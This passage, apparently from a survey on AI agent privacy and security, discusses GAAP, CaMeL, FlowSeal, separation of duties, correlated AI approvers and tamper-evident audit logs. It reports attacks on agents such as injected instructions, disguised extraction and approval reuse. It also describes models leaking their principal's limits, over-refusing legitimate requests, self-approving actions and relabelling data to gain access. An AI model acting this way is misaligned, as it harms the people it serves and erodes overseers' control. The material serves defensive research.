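GAAP also covers disclosures that contain none of the protected text. If the assistant books a physiotherapist only when the diagnosis calls for one, the booking reveals something about the diagnosis, so GAAP labels the steps that depend on a decision like this. When it blocks a call, it also labels the error, because an attacker could otherwise learn from the refusal.

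Some steps, such as finding the date of the operation, need a model to read the letter. GAAP treats the model's host as an outside party and asks the claimant's permission. If the claimant agrees and the model then writes a new plan, every call in that plan inherits the letter's label. GAAP doesn't require the model, its provider or the tools to be trustworthy, but it does depend on its own code, the user's answers and accurate annotations. Stanley and colleagues hope that an open-source community will check the annotations. If an annotation left out a recipient, data could reach that recipient without GAAP asking the user.

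None of seven attacks succeeded against GAAP in a test on 20 tasks using GPT-5.6 Sol. All seven worked on some tasks against an unprotected agent, and five worked against each of two alternatives that rely on a model's judgement. A correct implementation of GAAP should always stop these attacks, so the test mostly confirms that the code matches the design.

GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the unprotected agent. It did about as well as that agent on AgentDojo and 10% worse on the benchmark from *AgentDyn* (2026), whose tasks take unexpected turns. Both of these runs assumed that the user approved every disclosure. Across the two benchmarks, GAAP took an average of 188 seconds per task, compared with 28 for the unprotected agent, and the total model bill rose from $28.25 to $80.78.

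In a separate run of 100 tasks, GAAP asked the user 1.5 questions per task, or 3.8 when it couldn't save the answers. Eighty of the tasks were variations on the other 20, so saved answers may have helped more than they would in ordinary use. One early task required 57 questions without saved answers and seven with them, which may still be enough to make a user stop reading the questions.

GAAP cannot protect what the user types. If a user types "File the claim for my knee operation", the model's host learns about the operation before GAAP can do anything. Stanley and colleagues advise users to refer to private data by name, as in "given my age" instead of "as a 20-year-old", but few people would think of that while asking for help. The host also learns when the user makes each request.

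GAAP also does not protect integrity. In one test, the plan was written before anyone had looked at the mailbox, and it used a model to find the latest password-reset email. The model picked one from an unsafe sender, and the plan used it without further checks.

The labels also stop working once the data has left. If the claimant lets the host read the letter, GAAP can't stop the host's staff from copying it. Preventing that would take other techniques, such as encrypted processing. If the provider runs GAAP on its own servers, as Stanley and colleagues suggest for hosted agents, GAAP still helps against injected instructions, but the provider controls the software that is supposed to limit the provider.

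### CaMeL and planning in advance

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also has a model write a program before the agent reads anything. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes the two-model pattern that CaMeL builds on. A privileged model can call tools but never sees untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads that data but has no tools. A forged email from the clinic might lead the quarantined model to return a wrong account number, but it can't add a step to the program.

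CaMeL can also check where data goes, but only if someone has written the policies in advance. Without them, according to *Language-Based Agent Control*, CaMeL keeps the two models apart but doesn't check data flows. Unlike GAAP, CaMeL treats the user's prompt as trusted and doesn't build up the user's permissions over time.

Later work shows how much preparation this takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents. The planner writes code to process tool replies it hasn't seen, so the researchers had to add the format of each tool's replies to that tool's description. They consider this a modest, one-time job, but it would be a lot of work for the many public tools that don't declare their output format. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the approach to agents that operate a screen, where the planner must write branches for what the screen might show.

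CaMeL does worst when a task can't be planned from the request alone. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that in the AgentDyn tests, no attacks succeeded against any model running under CaMeL, but none of the models completed a task either. According to *AutoDojo*, only 18 of AgentDyn's 60 requests are fully specified. *AgentDyn* found that nearly all other defences with near-perfect scores on older benchmarks also struggled on its tasks. GAAP's loss is probably smaller because it lets the model see selected results and write a new plan, which the original CaMeL does not allow.

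### When several people read the answer

So far each message has had one recipient. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) retells an example from the OpenID Foundation in which a chief financial officer connects an agent to a channel in Slack, a workplace chat service. A junior analyst asks the agent about the quarter's compensation budget. The officer is allowed to open the salary files, so the agent reads them, and its answer shows the chief executive's salary to everyone in the channel.

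Kolhe's solution is to work out what every reader is allowed to see before the agent fetches anything, then give the agent a credential limited to that data. Suppose the claimant, the claimant's partner and a benefits adviser from the claimant's employer share a chat, and someone asks how the knee claim is going. The permissions below are invented.

| Item | Claimant | Partner | Adviser | Shared answer |
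|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's letter | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Payment to the clinic | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Status of the claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Date of return to work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

As sets, this is

{letter, payment, status, date} ∩ {letter, status, date} ∩ {payment, status, date} = {status, date}

The assistant fetches only the status and the date for the chat, and can send the claimant the other details privately. But if a fourth person joins later and scrolls back, they can read an answer that the software checked for only three people. To prevent this, the software would have to hide old messages from newcomers or check the messages again for each newcomer.

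Kolhe, who works in Okta's AI agent security business, gives no measurements but cites four critical vulnerabilities from 2025. In three of them, data went to a destination that nobody had checked. In the Slack case, Slack's software fetched a preview of a link with private data in its address, which sent that data to an attacker's server. The fourth, at ServiceNow, let an attacker impersonate a user. An audience check might not have stopped that attack, because the system would have treated the attacker as someone entitled to the answer.

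Families and friends share assistants too, but they don't keep a record of which files each person may open, as employers usually do. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants organised around one user that came to involve other people. The risks include exposing stored data to people who share the assistant and mistaking another person's speech for the user's. In the chat shared by the claimant and the adviser, for example, an assistant might treat the adviser's "please post the letter" as an instruction from the claimant.

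The clinic could itself release only the data that all three readers are allowed to see. But it would have to rely on the developer's software for the list of people in the chat, and it could not verify that list.

### Keeping secrets from the other side

Sometimes the agent has to talk to the party it should keep a secret from. Suppose the insurer offers $1,200 towards the $1,840 bill, and the claimant tells the assistant to accept $1,500 or more. The insurer then asks what the claimant would settle for. The insurer is entitled to the claim documents, and the assistant can't stop replying, so whether the $1,500 minimum stays private depends on what the model writes.

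*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests 13 models with a benchmark called PrincipalBench. A principal briefs the agent, and another model then plays a counterparty that probes and pressures the agent. When the principal is selling a used car, for example, the agent fails if it names the seller's minimum price, gives in to an ultimatum or hints that the seller is eager. It also fails if it refuses a reasonable request from the principal, such as summarising the principal's own notes.

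Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of runs, and GLM-4.6 failed in 46.0%. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 53.6% to 75.3% because they refused far more often than the nine better models. They also leaked less than those nine, so a test that counted only leaks would have ranked them first.

Li and Shi wrote a prompt with seven rules, such as treating the counterparty as a stranger and declining without naming what is being withheld. The prompt didn't help the three models that refused too much. They also trained smaller models to imitate a model that had the prompt. In every version they tried, fewer leaks came with more refusals, which they take as evidence of a structural limit.

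Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, give a reason to doubt that. During their training, a second model reads each reply and tries to reconstruct the principal's private facts. The leakage score is

L = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the severity of fact i, from 1 to 3, and sᵢ is how much of it the second model recovers, from 0 to 1. If the private facts are the claimant's limit (severity 3), a deadline (2) and a preferred payment method (1), a reply that reveals only the deadline scores 2/6, or 33%. The reward is the usefulness of the reply minus half of L, so a model gains little by refusing everything.

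The table compares results on PrincipalBench. The figures for the 4B model come from Huang and colleagues, and the others from Li and Shi.

| Models | Leaks | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models with low failure rates | 12% | 14% |
| Three models that refuse too much | 3% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained by Li and Shi | 12.0% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by Huang and colleagues | 10.2% | 11.1% |

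Training cut the 4B model's refusals by almost three-quarters. Its leaks also fell, but by so little that the drop could be chance. The model also refused so much before training that it had a lot of room to improve. Still, the result weakens the claim that reducing refusals must increase leaks.

On Huang and colleagues' own benchmark, the leakage score was 11.27% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 19.31% for GPT-5.5, which disclosed the user's budget in one rental negotiation. Training reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score from 37.03% to 5.63% and made its replies slightly more useful, though the test resembled the training material. A prompt about loyalty was less reliable, lowering GPT-5.5's score to 16.32% but raising Claude Opus 4.8's to 12.45%. The trained models still leaked information, mostly by saying more than they needed to, such as telling an insurer that the claimant's rent is due when asking for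 faster payment.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measures the harm a leak causes using SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which the counterparty follows a fixed program that exploits any limit the agent discloses. An agent succeeds if it reaches the right outcome without breaching its duties of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. A simple rule-based agent succeeded in 92% of negotiations, while 17 open-weight models ranged from 6% to 75%. The models disclosed their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, and they breached at least one duty in 48% of the deals they made.

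When the rule-based agent added one sentence stating its limit, its average share of the available gain fell from 70% to zero. This is close to a worst case because, as Liu notes, today's models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. He also tested no leading commercial models and turned off extended reasoning where he could, so an assistant the claimant would buy may succeed more often.

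Liu tried three remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of the agent's duties to its principal had no significant effect on overall success. Li and Shi's prompt reduced breaches, but it also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%, and overall success fell by 7 points. A code check on binding actions stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but didn't affect disclosures because it didn't inspect the messages.

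### Combining discretion with enforcement

Flow rules wouldn't fully handle the insurer's question either. Every offer the assistant makes depends on the $1,500 limit, so strict tracking would label every offer as derived from the limit and block them all. If a rule exempts offers, software can't easily distinguish a sensible offer from one that reveals the limit, so the model has to make that judgement.

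But an attacker can influence the model's judgement, because the attacker writes much of what the model reads. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested detailed instructions that required an agent to verify who was asking and get consent before releasing anything. Older attacks extracted 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items. New ones, which disguised the request as routine shared work or spread it over separate channels, extracted 43.8% to 75.6%. Often the agent didn't recognise that anyone was asking for private information, so it never began the checks.

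Shim and colleagues' alternative, FlowSeal, intercepts every message or shared document before it leaves. It takes its labels from the data's source, such as an email's sender or a document's access list. If the user hasn't already authorised or barred the recipient, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed text and labels the text "safe" or "blocked". This model has no access to the conversation, so the other party has less opportunity to manipulate it. Leaks fell to between 0 and 3.3%, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best alternative. The separate model can still make mistakes, and the researchers exclude prompt injection and assume that the agent and its tools are trustworthy.

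The two approaches suit different secrets. Software can block the claimant's psychotherapy notes outright, because no negotiation over a knee claim requires them. The settlement limit has to be protected by the model itself, so it is less secure, even against the developer, which can retrain the model or change its system prompt. If the flow check runs on the claimant's machine and the developer can't update it alone, the notes stay on that machine however the developer changes the prompt.

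## Separation of duties

Separation of duties divides an operation so that no single party can both propose and approve it. It applies to the whole operation the same idea as a flow check on the claimant's machine, which can bind the developer because the developer doesn't run it. Businesses separated duties long before they had computers. If one employee orders goods, another confirms that they arrived and a third pays the invoice, an employee who invents a supplier can't get the money out alone.

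An insurance assistant may need permission to read a surgeon's letter and permission to send documents to another company. Least privilege allows both because the assistant needs them, but it could misuse them without exceeding either. Separation of duties lets the assistant keep both permissions but requires someone else to agree before it uses them together.

### The classic rules

Early computer security research mostly followed military needs, chiefly the need to keep secrets from people without clearance. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error. Their paper led to a workshop that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

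Clark and Wilson's basic rule was that whoever certifies a program as correct may not also run it on live data. They also tied each permission to a specific combination of user, program and the data the program may access for that user. Even if a clinic's AI assistant can open every patient's file, this second rule would let each patient use it only on their own file.

The division of roles can change from one transaction to the next. For example, two clerks may each prepare and approve payments, as long as neither approves a payment they prepared. Nash and Poland report that businesses also use this dynamic separation of duties, and that software can enforce it efficiently.

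Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), deal with advisers whose clients compete. A market analyst who knows one oil company's plans may not advise its rival, but may still advise a bank. The policy puts competing clients in the same conflict-of-interest class. An analyst can start with any client in a class, and that choice closes off the others. If x is a file's class and y the client it concerns, an analyst who has already read the files c may open file r only if

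for every c: x_c ≠ x_r or y_c = y_r

What the analyst may read next therefore depends on what they have already read. Similarly, Silverlock's finance agent can no longer contact outside parties once it receives a protected report.

If the assistant's developer also sold insurers an agent that settles claims, the claimant's file and the insurer's negotiating file would belong to the same conflict class. An agent that had read the claimant's $1,500 minimum could not open the insurer's file.

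Information can also cross the wall indirectly. If two analysts advise rival oil companies and both also advise the same bank, one could copy an oil company's secrets into the bank's file, where the other could read them. Brewer and Nash therefore bar analysts from writing to one client's file while they can read another client's identifiable information. An assistant's memory creates a similar route, because a note saved while serving the claimant could later reach the agent serving the insurer. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objects that Brewer and Nash's rule leaves analysts with almost no write access, and proposes adding new walls as information moves.

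Brewer and Nash apply their rule to the person rather than the program they use, because otherwise an analyst could open one oil company's file in one program and its rival's in another. A developer might similarly start a fresh copy of its agent for the insurer and call it independent. But if the developer can read what both copies have read, it is in the same position as the analyst using two programs.

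The modern standard for separation of duties is control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. It requires an organisation to identify which duties need separating and to set access rights accordingly. For instance, the people who administer access control should not also administer audits. The stated aim is to reduce the risk of malicious activity "without collusion", so that aim does not cover two people who conspire. An organisation can meet AC-5 using only its own staff, which protects it from a dishonest employee but does not protect customers from the organisation itself.

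### Dividing the insurance claim

The table splits submitting the knee claim into four duties. It compares a developer that performs all of them with an arrangement that divides them among several parties.

| Duty | Task in the claim | One company | Separate parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Fill in the form and choose the attachments and recipient | The assistant | The assistant |
| Approve | Check the submission against what the claimant asked for | A second agent from the developer | The claimant, through a company that holds their credentials |
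| Execute | Send exactly what the approver saw | The developer's harness | The approval company sends the form; the clinic and the bank send their own documents |
| Review | Compare what went out with what the claimant approved | The developer's compliance team | An auditor that the claimant or a regulator chooses |

When one company fills all the roles, the approving agent may notice that the assistant has attached a letter about a blood test, but a manager at the developer can give instructions to everyone involved. When separate parties fill the roles, the developer can still propose a bad submission but can't send it with the claimant's credentials. The clinic also sends its letter directly to the insurer, so the assistant needs a copy only if it has to read the letter to fill in the form.

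### Jing's four roles

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built and tested such a division for an agent that runs commands on a computer. It works as follows:

1. A planner drafts an action, either as an ordinary text command or as a structured record that names an operation from a fixed list and the exact files involved.
2. A policy gate applies 17 rules and answers allow, ask or deny. "Ask" refers the action to a person, and no reply within the time limit counts as a refusal.
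3. An executor checks the approval again and runs the action.
4. An auditor reviews the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved. It has no part in the decision itself.

Each approval covers the exact bytes that will run. The gate records a fingerprint of the file it approves, and the executor won't run the file if its fingerprint has changed. The executor also marks each approval as used, so the agent can't use it twice.

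Jing added both features after earlier versions failed. At first, an approval covered only the description of an action, and in two of seven tests a file altered after approval deleted a decoy file. After the fix, no altered file ran in any of the seven tests. Another early version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Making approvals single-use raised this to 100%. Jing found four faults in total, all by running tests rather than reviewing the design. One of them made the gate refuse valid requests, which made it look more secure.

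The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get around the rules, 31 attempts to tamper with or misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing policy file. Of the 122 attempts to get around the rules, 117 could run, and the attack figures below cover those.

| Configuration | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
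| No control | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate for text commands only | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, with a byte check before execution | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The byte check made no difference to these attacks because it targets a different problem. With the check, the system blocked 90.3% of approval attacks, up from 61.3%.

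The last large improvement came from the sandbox, a barrier in the operating system that limits where the agent can write. The final 7.7% therefore reflects the sandbox's protection as well as that of the four roles. The sandbox also caused all six refusals of ordinary tasks. The gate had allowed these tasks, but the sandbox permitted a different set of folders. Aligning the two sets might allow some of the tasks to proceed.

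The 7.7% is partly a prediction, because Jing modelled the sandbox's behaviour for the full benchmark. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result, and five of those (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is a coincidence, since none of the five attacks that the model predicted would succeed did so. Jing's paired test of 88 attacks, with the sandbox on and off, provides better evidence. Forty-five attacks that the sandbox had stopped succeeded without it, and none that had succeeded with it failed without it.

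Jing also counted an action as carried out whenever the gate returned "ask", on the pessimistic assumption that the agent would approve its own request. The results therefore measure how well the gate and the sandbox work without an independent human approver. A careful person might have stopped some of the remaining attacks, but the experiment didn't measure how many.

Jing tested a simpler control, an instruction to seek approval before anything dangerous, and the headline figures use the same scoring, which counts a request for approval as permission. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each judged 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations and 94.7% of attempts to get around the rules. Because of the scoring, these percentages do not show how often the models disobeyed. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on dangerous operations although it asked for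 confirmation in about a third of all its calls. The figures do show that the instruction gives little protection if no independent party decides on the request. Five repeats of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

Jing worked alone, on one Windows computer, and the paper is a preprint. For the insurance claim, the larger problem is that the benchmark consists of system commands, not confidential records. A rule can identify a protected file by its location, but a letter's location doesn't show whether it belongs to the knee claim. Limits on where an agent may write would not stop an assistant from putting the contents of a permitted letter into a permitted email. Jing also leaves out collusion between agents and assumes that the agent cannot change the gate, the policy or the log, but a developer that ran this system could change all three.

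### Approvers that are not independent

Jing cites a warning from an industry analysis that agents can get around separation of duties by sending requests through one another. The insurance assistant might have one sub-agent that fills in the form and another that approves it. If each can ask the other for approval, the assistant is approving its own work, even though the log shows two names.

Two approvers help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each wrongly consents to 10% of improper requests. If their errors are independent, both consent in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of cases. If the second simply copies the first, both consent in 10%. For cases in between, let e be each approver's error rate and ρ the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The chance that both wrongly consent is

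e² + ρ · e(1 − e)

Different AI models make quite similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. With a correlation of 0.77, the two approvers in the example would both consent to 7.9% of improper requests, compared with 1.9% to 3.7% in the human range. Forecasting differs from approving a disclosure, so these percentages only illustrate how much correlation can matter.

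Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, and warns that this could lead to correlated failures as people rely more on AI to check AI. Using another company's model to approve an agent's actions may therefore provide a less independent check than the change of company suggests.

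Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or model family, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes. An agent that approves another agent's actions could let a wrong attachment through for the same reason.

Adding more approvers doesn't solve this. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much the share of correct votes varies among N agents, each of which is right with probability p:

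p(1 − p)/N · (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As the panel grows, the variation shrinks towards zero if errors are independent, but never falls below p(1 − p)ρ if they are correlated, where p is each voter's error rate and ρ is the correlation between errors. N correlated votes are therefore equivalent to only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.77, three votes are equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes, and no number of votes is equivalent to more than 1.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this on panels of models that grade answers. Nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

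Extra reviewers can also refuse good requests. *The More the Better?* (2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent on a financial review task. The team can improve detection at most by the number of problems the single agent misses, but there is no such limit on its false alarms. With one of the models, Qwen3.5 27B, the team was no more accurate overall than the single agent. The paper recommends measuring misses and false alarms separately, and giving the single agent as many model calls as the team. A developer that advertises three approving agents should therefore show that they catch more bad requests than a single agent does when asked three times.

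Approvers are more likely to make different mistakes if they work in different ways. For filters that screen data moving between security domains, NIST defines independence as a different code base with different supporting libraries. An approver of the insurance claim would also need different inputs. If the assistant and the approving model both read the forged email from the clinic, one attacker can mislead both. A fixed rule about permitted recipients does not depend on the email's wording, and the claimant may remember that the clinic never asked for bank statements. Jing expects rules to catch some problems that models miss, and vice versa, but did not test a gate that combines the two.

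Even approvers with unrelated errors offer no protection if they answer to the same company and that company wants the data. If the developer decides to use the claimant's diagnosis for advertising, it can instruct both approvers to consent, or replace the one that refuses. Both will then consent, however low their error rates were.

### When the agent writes its own labels

An agent can also widen its access without approving anything, by writing the labels that the access rules depend on. Suppose the assistant first sorts the clinic's folders into "medical" and "administrative" by title. A rule then lets it open administrative folders freely but requires the claimant's approval for medical ones. If the assistant labels the psychotherapy folder "administrative", it can open the notes without asking, even though the rule hasn't changed and the gate applies it correctly.

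*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes an "authorship hazard", in which the party that a policy is meant to restrict helps to write it. Lee and Lee, who work at the Korea Trade Network, study dataspaces, in which companies exchange records under contracts that software enforces. An agent that prepares a company's data for sharing may draft both the policy and the sensitivity label for each field. The agent could make a mistake in the draft, or follow an instruction that someone hid in the name of a database column.

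Lee and Lee made 90 changes to a simulated agreement about trade documents, one at a time, and checked each version against 344,512 possible requests. Seventy-five of the changes altered who could access something or weakened a duty to protect it. Six of these only moved a field, such as the recipient of a shipment, to a less sensitive category. Each of the six opened up access and reduced the number of fields the software had to anonymise from three to two.

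A checker that compared only the old and new policy text missed all six, because the text was identical. Progent's solver, which looks for calls that a new policy adds, would have the same problem if a rule referred to labels that changed outside the policy.

Changes to the text itself were easier to catch, but only when the checker's conditions were read broadly. With a narrow reading, the checker missed 33 of the 69 text changes that had an effect. When the conditions were read to cover any relaxation, it missed none of them but also flagged all 15 changes that had no effect.

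Lee and Lee's remedy is to let agents draft policies and labels but not publish them. Two people must approve any change that raises or lowers a label, and their approval can be used only once, for that exact draft. In the insurance claim example, the clinic would label its own folders and the assistant could only suggest corrections. This resembles Clark and Wilson's rule that whoever certifies a program may not run it.

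The remedy has not been fully tested. Lee and Lee have not built the registry that would hold the labels, and they counted a risky change as handled once the software sent it to the approvers. It is unknown whether the approvers would notice the risk. Moving a folder from "medical" to "administrative", for example, looks much like correcting a filing error. If the approvers work for the assistant's developer, the developer can also relabel the folder deliberately.

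### Separating the companies

A developer that controls every component can undo the separation between them. Giving some duties to other organisations reduces that power, and how much depends on which duties they take on.

| Independent party | What the developer can no longer do alone | What it can still do | What the party sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data holder | Obtain records beyond the grant | Reuse records it has received | Its own records and the requests for them |
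| Approver | Approve its own request, or alter it afterwards | Propose a misleading request | The recipient and form, and perhaps the attachments |
| Reviewer | Decide whether its own conduct was acceptable | Act where the reviewer has no records | The history of access, and perhaps sample documents |

Of the three, only a reviewer with access to the developer's servers might discover that the developer had copied a letter stored there, and only afterwards.

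The approver also has to be independent in practice. If the developer pays it for each completed request, the approver loses income whenever it refuses. A fixed subscription paid by the claimant avoids this incentive to approve. Using an approver from the same corporate group as the developer would add no protection, since one board could direct both companies.

Each extra party adds delay. Lee and Lee measured the delay from checking every action against the current agreement, with the data provider and consumer running as separate programs. Each check added about 20 milliseconds, or roughly one second over a 50-step task. Reusing earlier answers for five seconds removed nearly all of this delay, but after someone revoked the agreement, the system allowed 99 more actions before the first refusal. An extra second hardly matters for an insurance claim, so checking every action is better than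 reusing answers there.

Human approvers take much longer, and their time costs money. Lee and Lee simulated a central office that reviews changes to sharing policies, with each approver handling 20 changes per period. At the lowest workload, with one draft from every five participating companies, three approvers kept up with 200 companies but fell steadily behind with 500. Across workloads, the office needed one approver for every 20 to 138 companies. These approvers reviewed only changes to the rules, so an office that had to approve individual disclosures for millions of insurance customers would need far more staff.

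Lee and Lee also simulated companies that review their own drafts and send only the riskiest changes to the central office. At a medium workload, three central approvers could serve 5,000 companies if no more than 2% of drafts reached them, but only 200 if 21% did. Nobody has measured the real share. The cost of approving the assistant's actions would likewise depend on how many of them reach a person. If that person costs $30 an hour and needs two minutes per decision, each question costs $1. One question per claim might be affordable, but asking about each of 30 tool calls would cost $30, which is more than many people would pay to have a form filled in. The claimant could approve the actions for free, but frequent prompts might tire them into approving without checking.

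If the approver reads every attachment, a break-in there could also expose the claimant's records. To reduce this risk, the clinic could give the approver a fingerprint of the surgeon's letter, and the approver could confirm that the attached file matches without opening it. This works only if the letter is sent unchanged. If the assistant summarises it, the fingerprint no longer matches, and somebody has to read the summary to know whether it mentions the blood test.

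## Audit trails and who checks them

Suppose the insurer receives a blood test letter that the claimant never meant to send. The claimant may have approved it by mistake, the assistant may have swapped an attachment, or one of the developer's engineers may have used the assistant's credentials. Anyone who investigates depends on the records somebody kept. An audit trail can't stop a disclosure, but it makes detection more likely if the company under review can't secretly edit or omit records.

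### What a record has to contain

This is one entry from the insurance claim, with invented details.

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Insurance assistant, form-filling sub-agent | Which program acted? |
| User | The claimant | Whose task was it? |
| Authority relied on | The claimant's approval of 14:02, for this form, these attachments and this recipient | Did the claimant agree to this exact action? |
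| Data touched | Surgeon's letter (medical) and proof of payment (financial), with a fingerprint of each file | Which documents left, and in which version? |
| Operation | Send to the insurer's claims address | What did the agent do with them? |
| Decision | Held under rule 3, then allowed after approval | Did the access check work? |
| Result | Insurer accepted the files and returned a claim number | Did the action take effect? |
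| Time | 2 April, 14:03:11 | Did the approval come first, and was it still valid? |

The list largely follows compliance guidance that Jing summarises. That guidance also calls for recording each event as it happens, because a summary written at the end of the task may omit what went wrong earlier. The software can write one entry when it decides on a call and another when the result arrives. If the program crashes in between, an investigator can still see that the assistant tried to send something.

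The audit log also needs entries for refused calls. Twenty refused attempts to open letters from a user's divorce lawyer suggest that someone has manipulated the assistant, even though no letter was disclosed. Access by the developer's own staff needs entries with the same fields. If an engineer opens a letter from the user's surgeon to fix a fault, the "authority relied on" field should identify the fault report, and an empty field would be a reason to ask questions.

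### Hash chains

A hash function produces fingerprints like those that tie an approval to a file's exact contents. Nobody can practically find a second text with the same fingerprint, which is also called a hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(entry i, hᵢ₋₁)

The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
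|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:01, read the surgeon's letter | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:02, read a letter from the divorce lawyer | 7c1e | a94f |
| 3 | 10:09, sent the form to the insurer | a94f | 03bd |

Suppose someone at the developer wants to hide the second access:

1. They change entry 2 to "10:02, read the payment record".
2. An auditor recalculates the hash of entry 2 from the new text and 7c1e, and gets e652.
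3. Entry 3 still gives a94f as the previous hash. The two codes differ, so the auditor knows that someone has altered the log.

A more careful employee would also store e652 as the hash of entry 2, copy it into entry 3 and recalculate the hash of entry 3, which would become 41d8. Every link would then match, and the auditor would find nothing wrong. The only remaining sign of tampering would be that the newest hash used to be 03bd.

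Someone outside the developer's organisation therefore has to hold the newest hash, such as the company that stores the claimant's credentials, an auditor, or an app on the claimant's phone. The holder learns nothing useful about the claim from four characters (or from the 64 of a common real hash), but can prove that the developer's chain no longer ends in that hash. Comparing the hashes would also reveal that the developer had removed entry 3 from the end, which leaves a shorter but otherwise valid chain.

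A log entry is protected only once the outside party receives a hash that covers it. If the developer sends a hash once a day, an employee has up to a day to rewrite the latest entries undetected. A mismatch also doesn't reveal what the original entry said, so the outside party needs a copy of the log, perhaps encrypted, to recover the text.

### Checking one entry among millions

To check a single entry against the newest hash of a chain, the claimant would need every entry that came after it. If the developer keeps one chain for all its customers, that could mean millions of entries about other people. A transparency log avoids this by arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree. With eight entries, it works like this:

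1. The developer hashes each entry, which gives h1 to h8.
2. It hashes neighbouring pairs together, so that h1 and h2 give h12, h3 and h4 give h34, and so on.
3. It repeats this with the results, first to get h1234 and h5678 and then a single hash called the root. An outside party keeps the root.
4. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the developer sends the claimant's app the entry and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678.
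5. The app hashes entry 3, combines the result with h4 to get h34, adds h12 to get h1234, and adds h5678 to get the root. If this matches the outside party's copy, the entry is in the log, unchanged.

For a log with n entries, the proof needs about log₂ n hashes. A log with a million entries needs only 20, which a phone can check in an instant. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, with new ones added only at the end.

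A dishonest developer could still keep two logs and show one to the claimant and the other to the auditor. The logs would have different roots, so the claimant and the auditor would discover this by comparing roots. If the developer has to publish each root where everyone sees the same one, they can each check against the published root without contacting each other.

### Events that never reach the log

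Hash chains and Merkle trees protect a log's integrity by making changes to its entries detectable, but they don't ensure that the log is complete. If an engineer opens the surgeon's letter with a database tool that doesn't write to the audit trail, every hash will still match.

Logs can lose entries even when everyone is honest. Jing measured this in the system that divides approving and running an agent's commands among four separate roles. The log recorded every stage of every action when the system handled one case at a time, but it lost entries when several programs wrote to it at once.

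| Programs writing at once | Entries lost before the fix | Entries lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

The fix lets only one program write at a time and makes it wait until the entry is on the disk. Each write then took about 4.5 times as long. Jing repeated the test five times at each level and found no losses. The log was a plain text file on one computer. A commercial service would probably use a database built for many simultaneous writers, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much such a service would lose. They do show that a log can lose nothing in a test with one writer and still lose entries when several programs write at once.

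In the first version, the tests also left 12 broken lines in the log, and the software that read it skipped such lines without a warning. Jing concludes that a separate check has to count them. A hash chain wouldn't necessarily reveal the loss, because software that links only the surviving entries still produces a valid chain. If the software numbers each call before it writes anything, a jump from 4,117 to 4,119 shows that an entry is missing.

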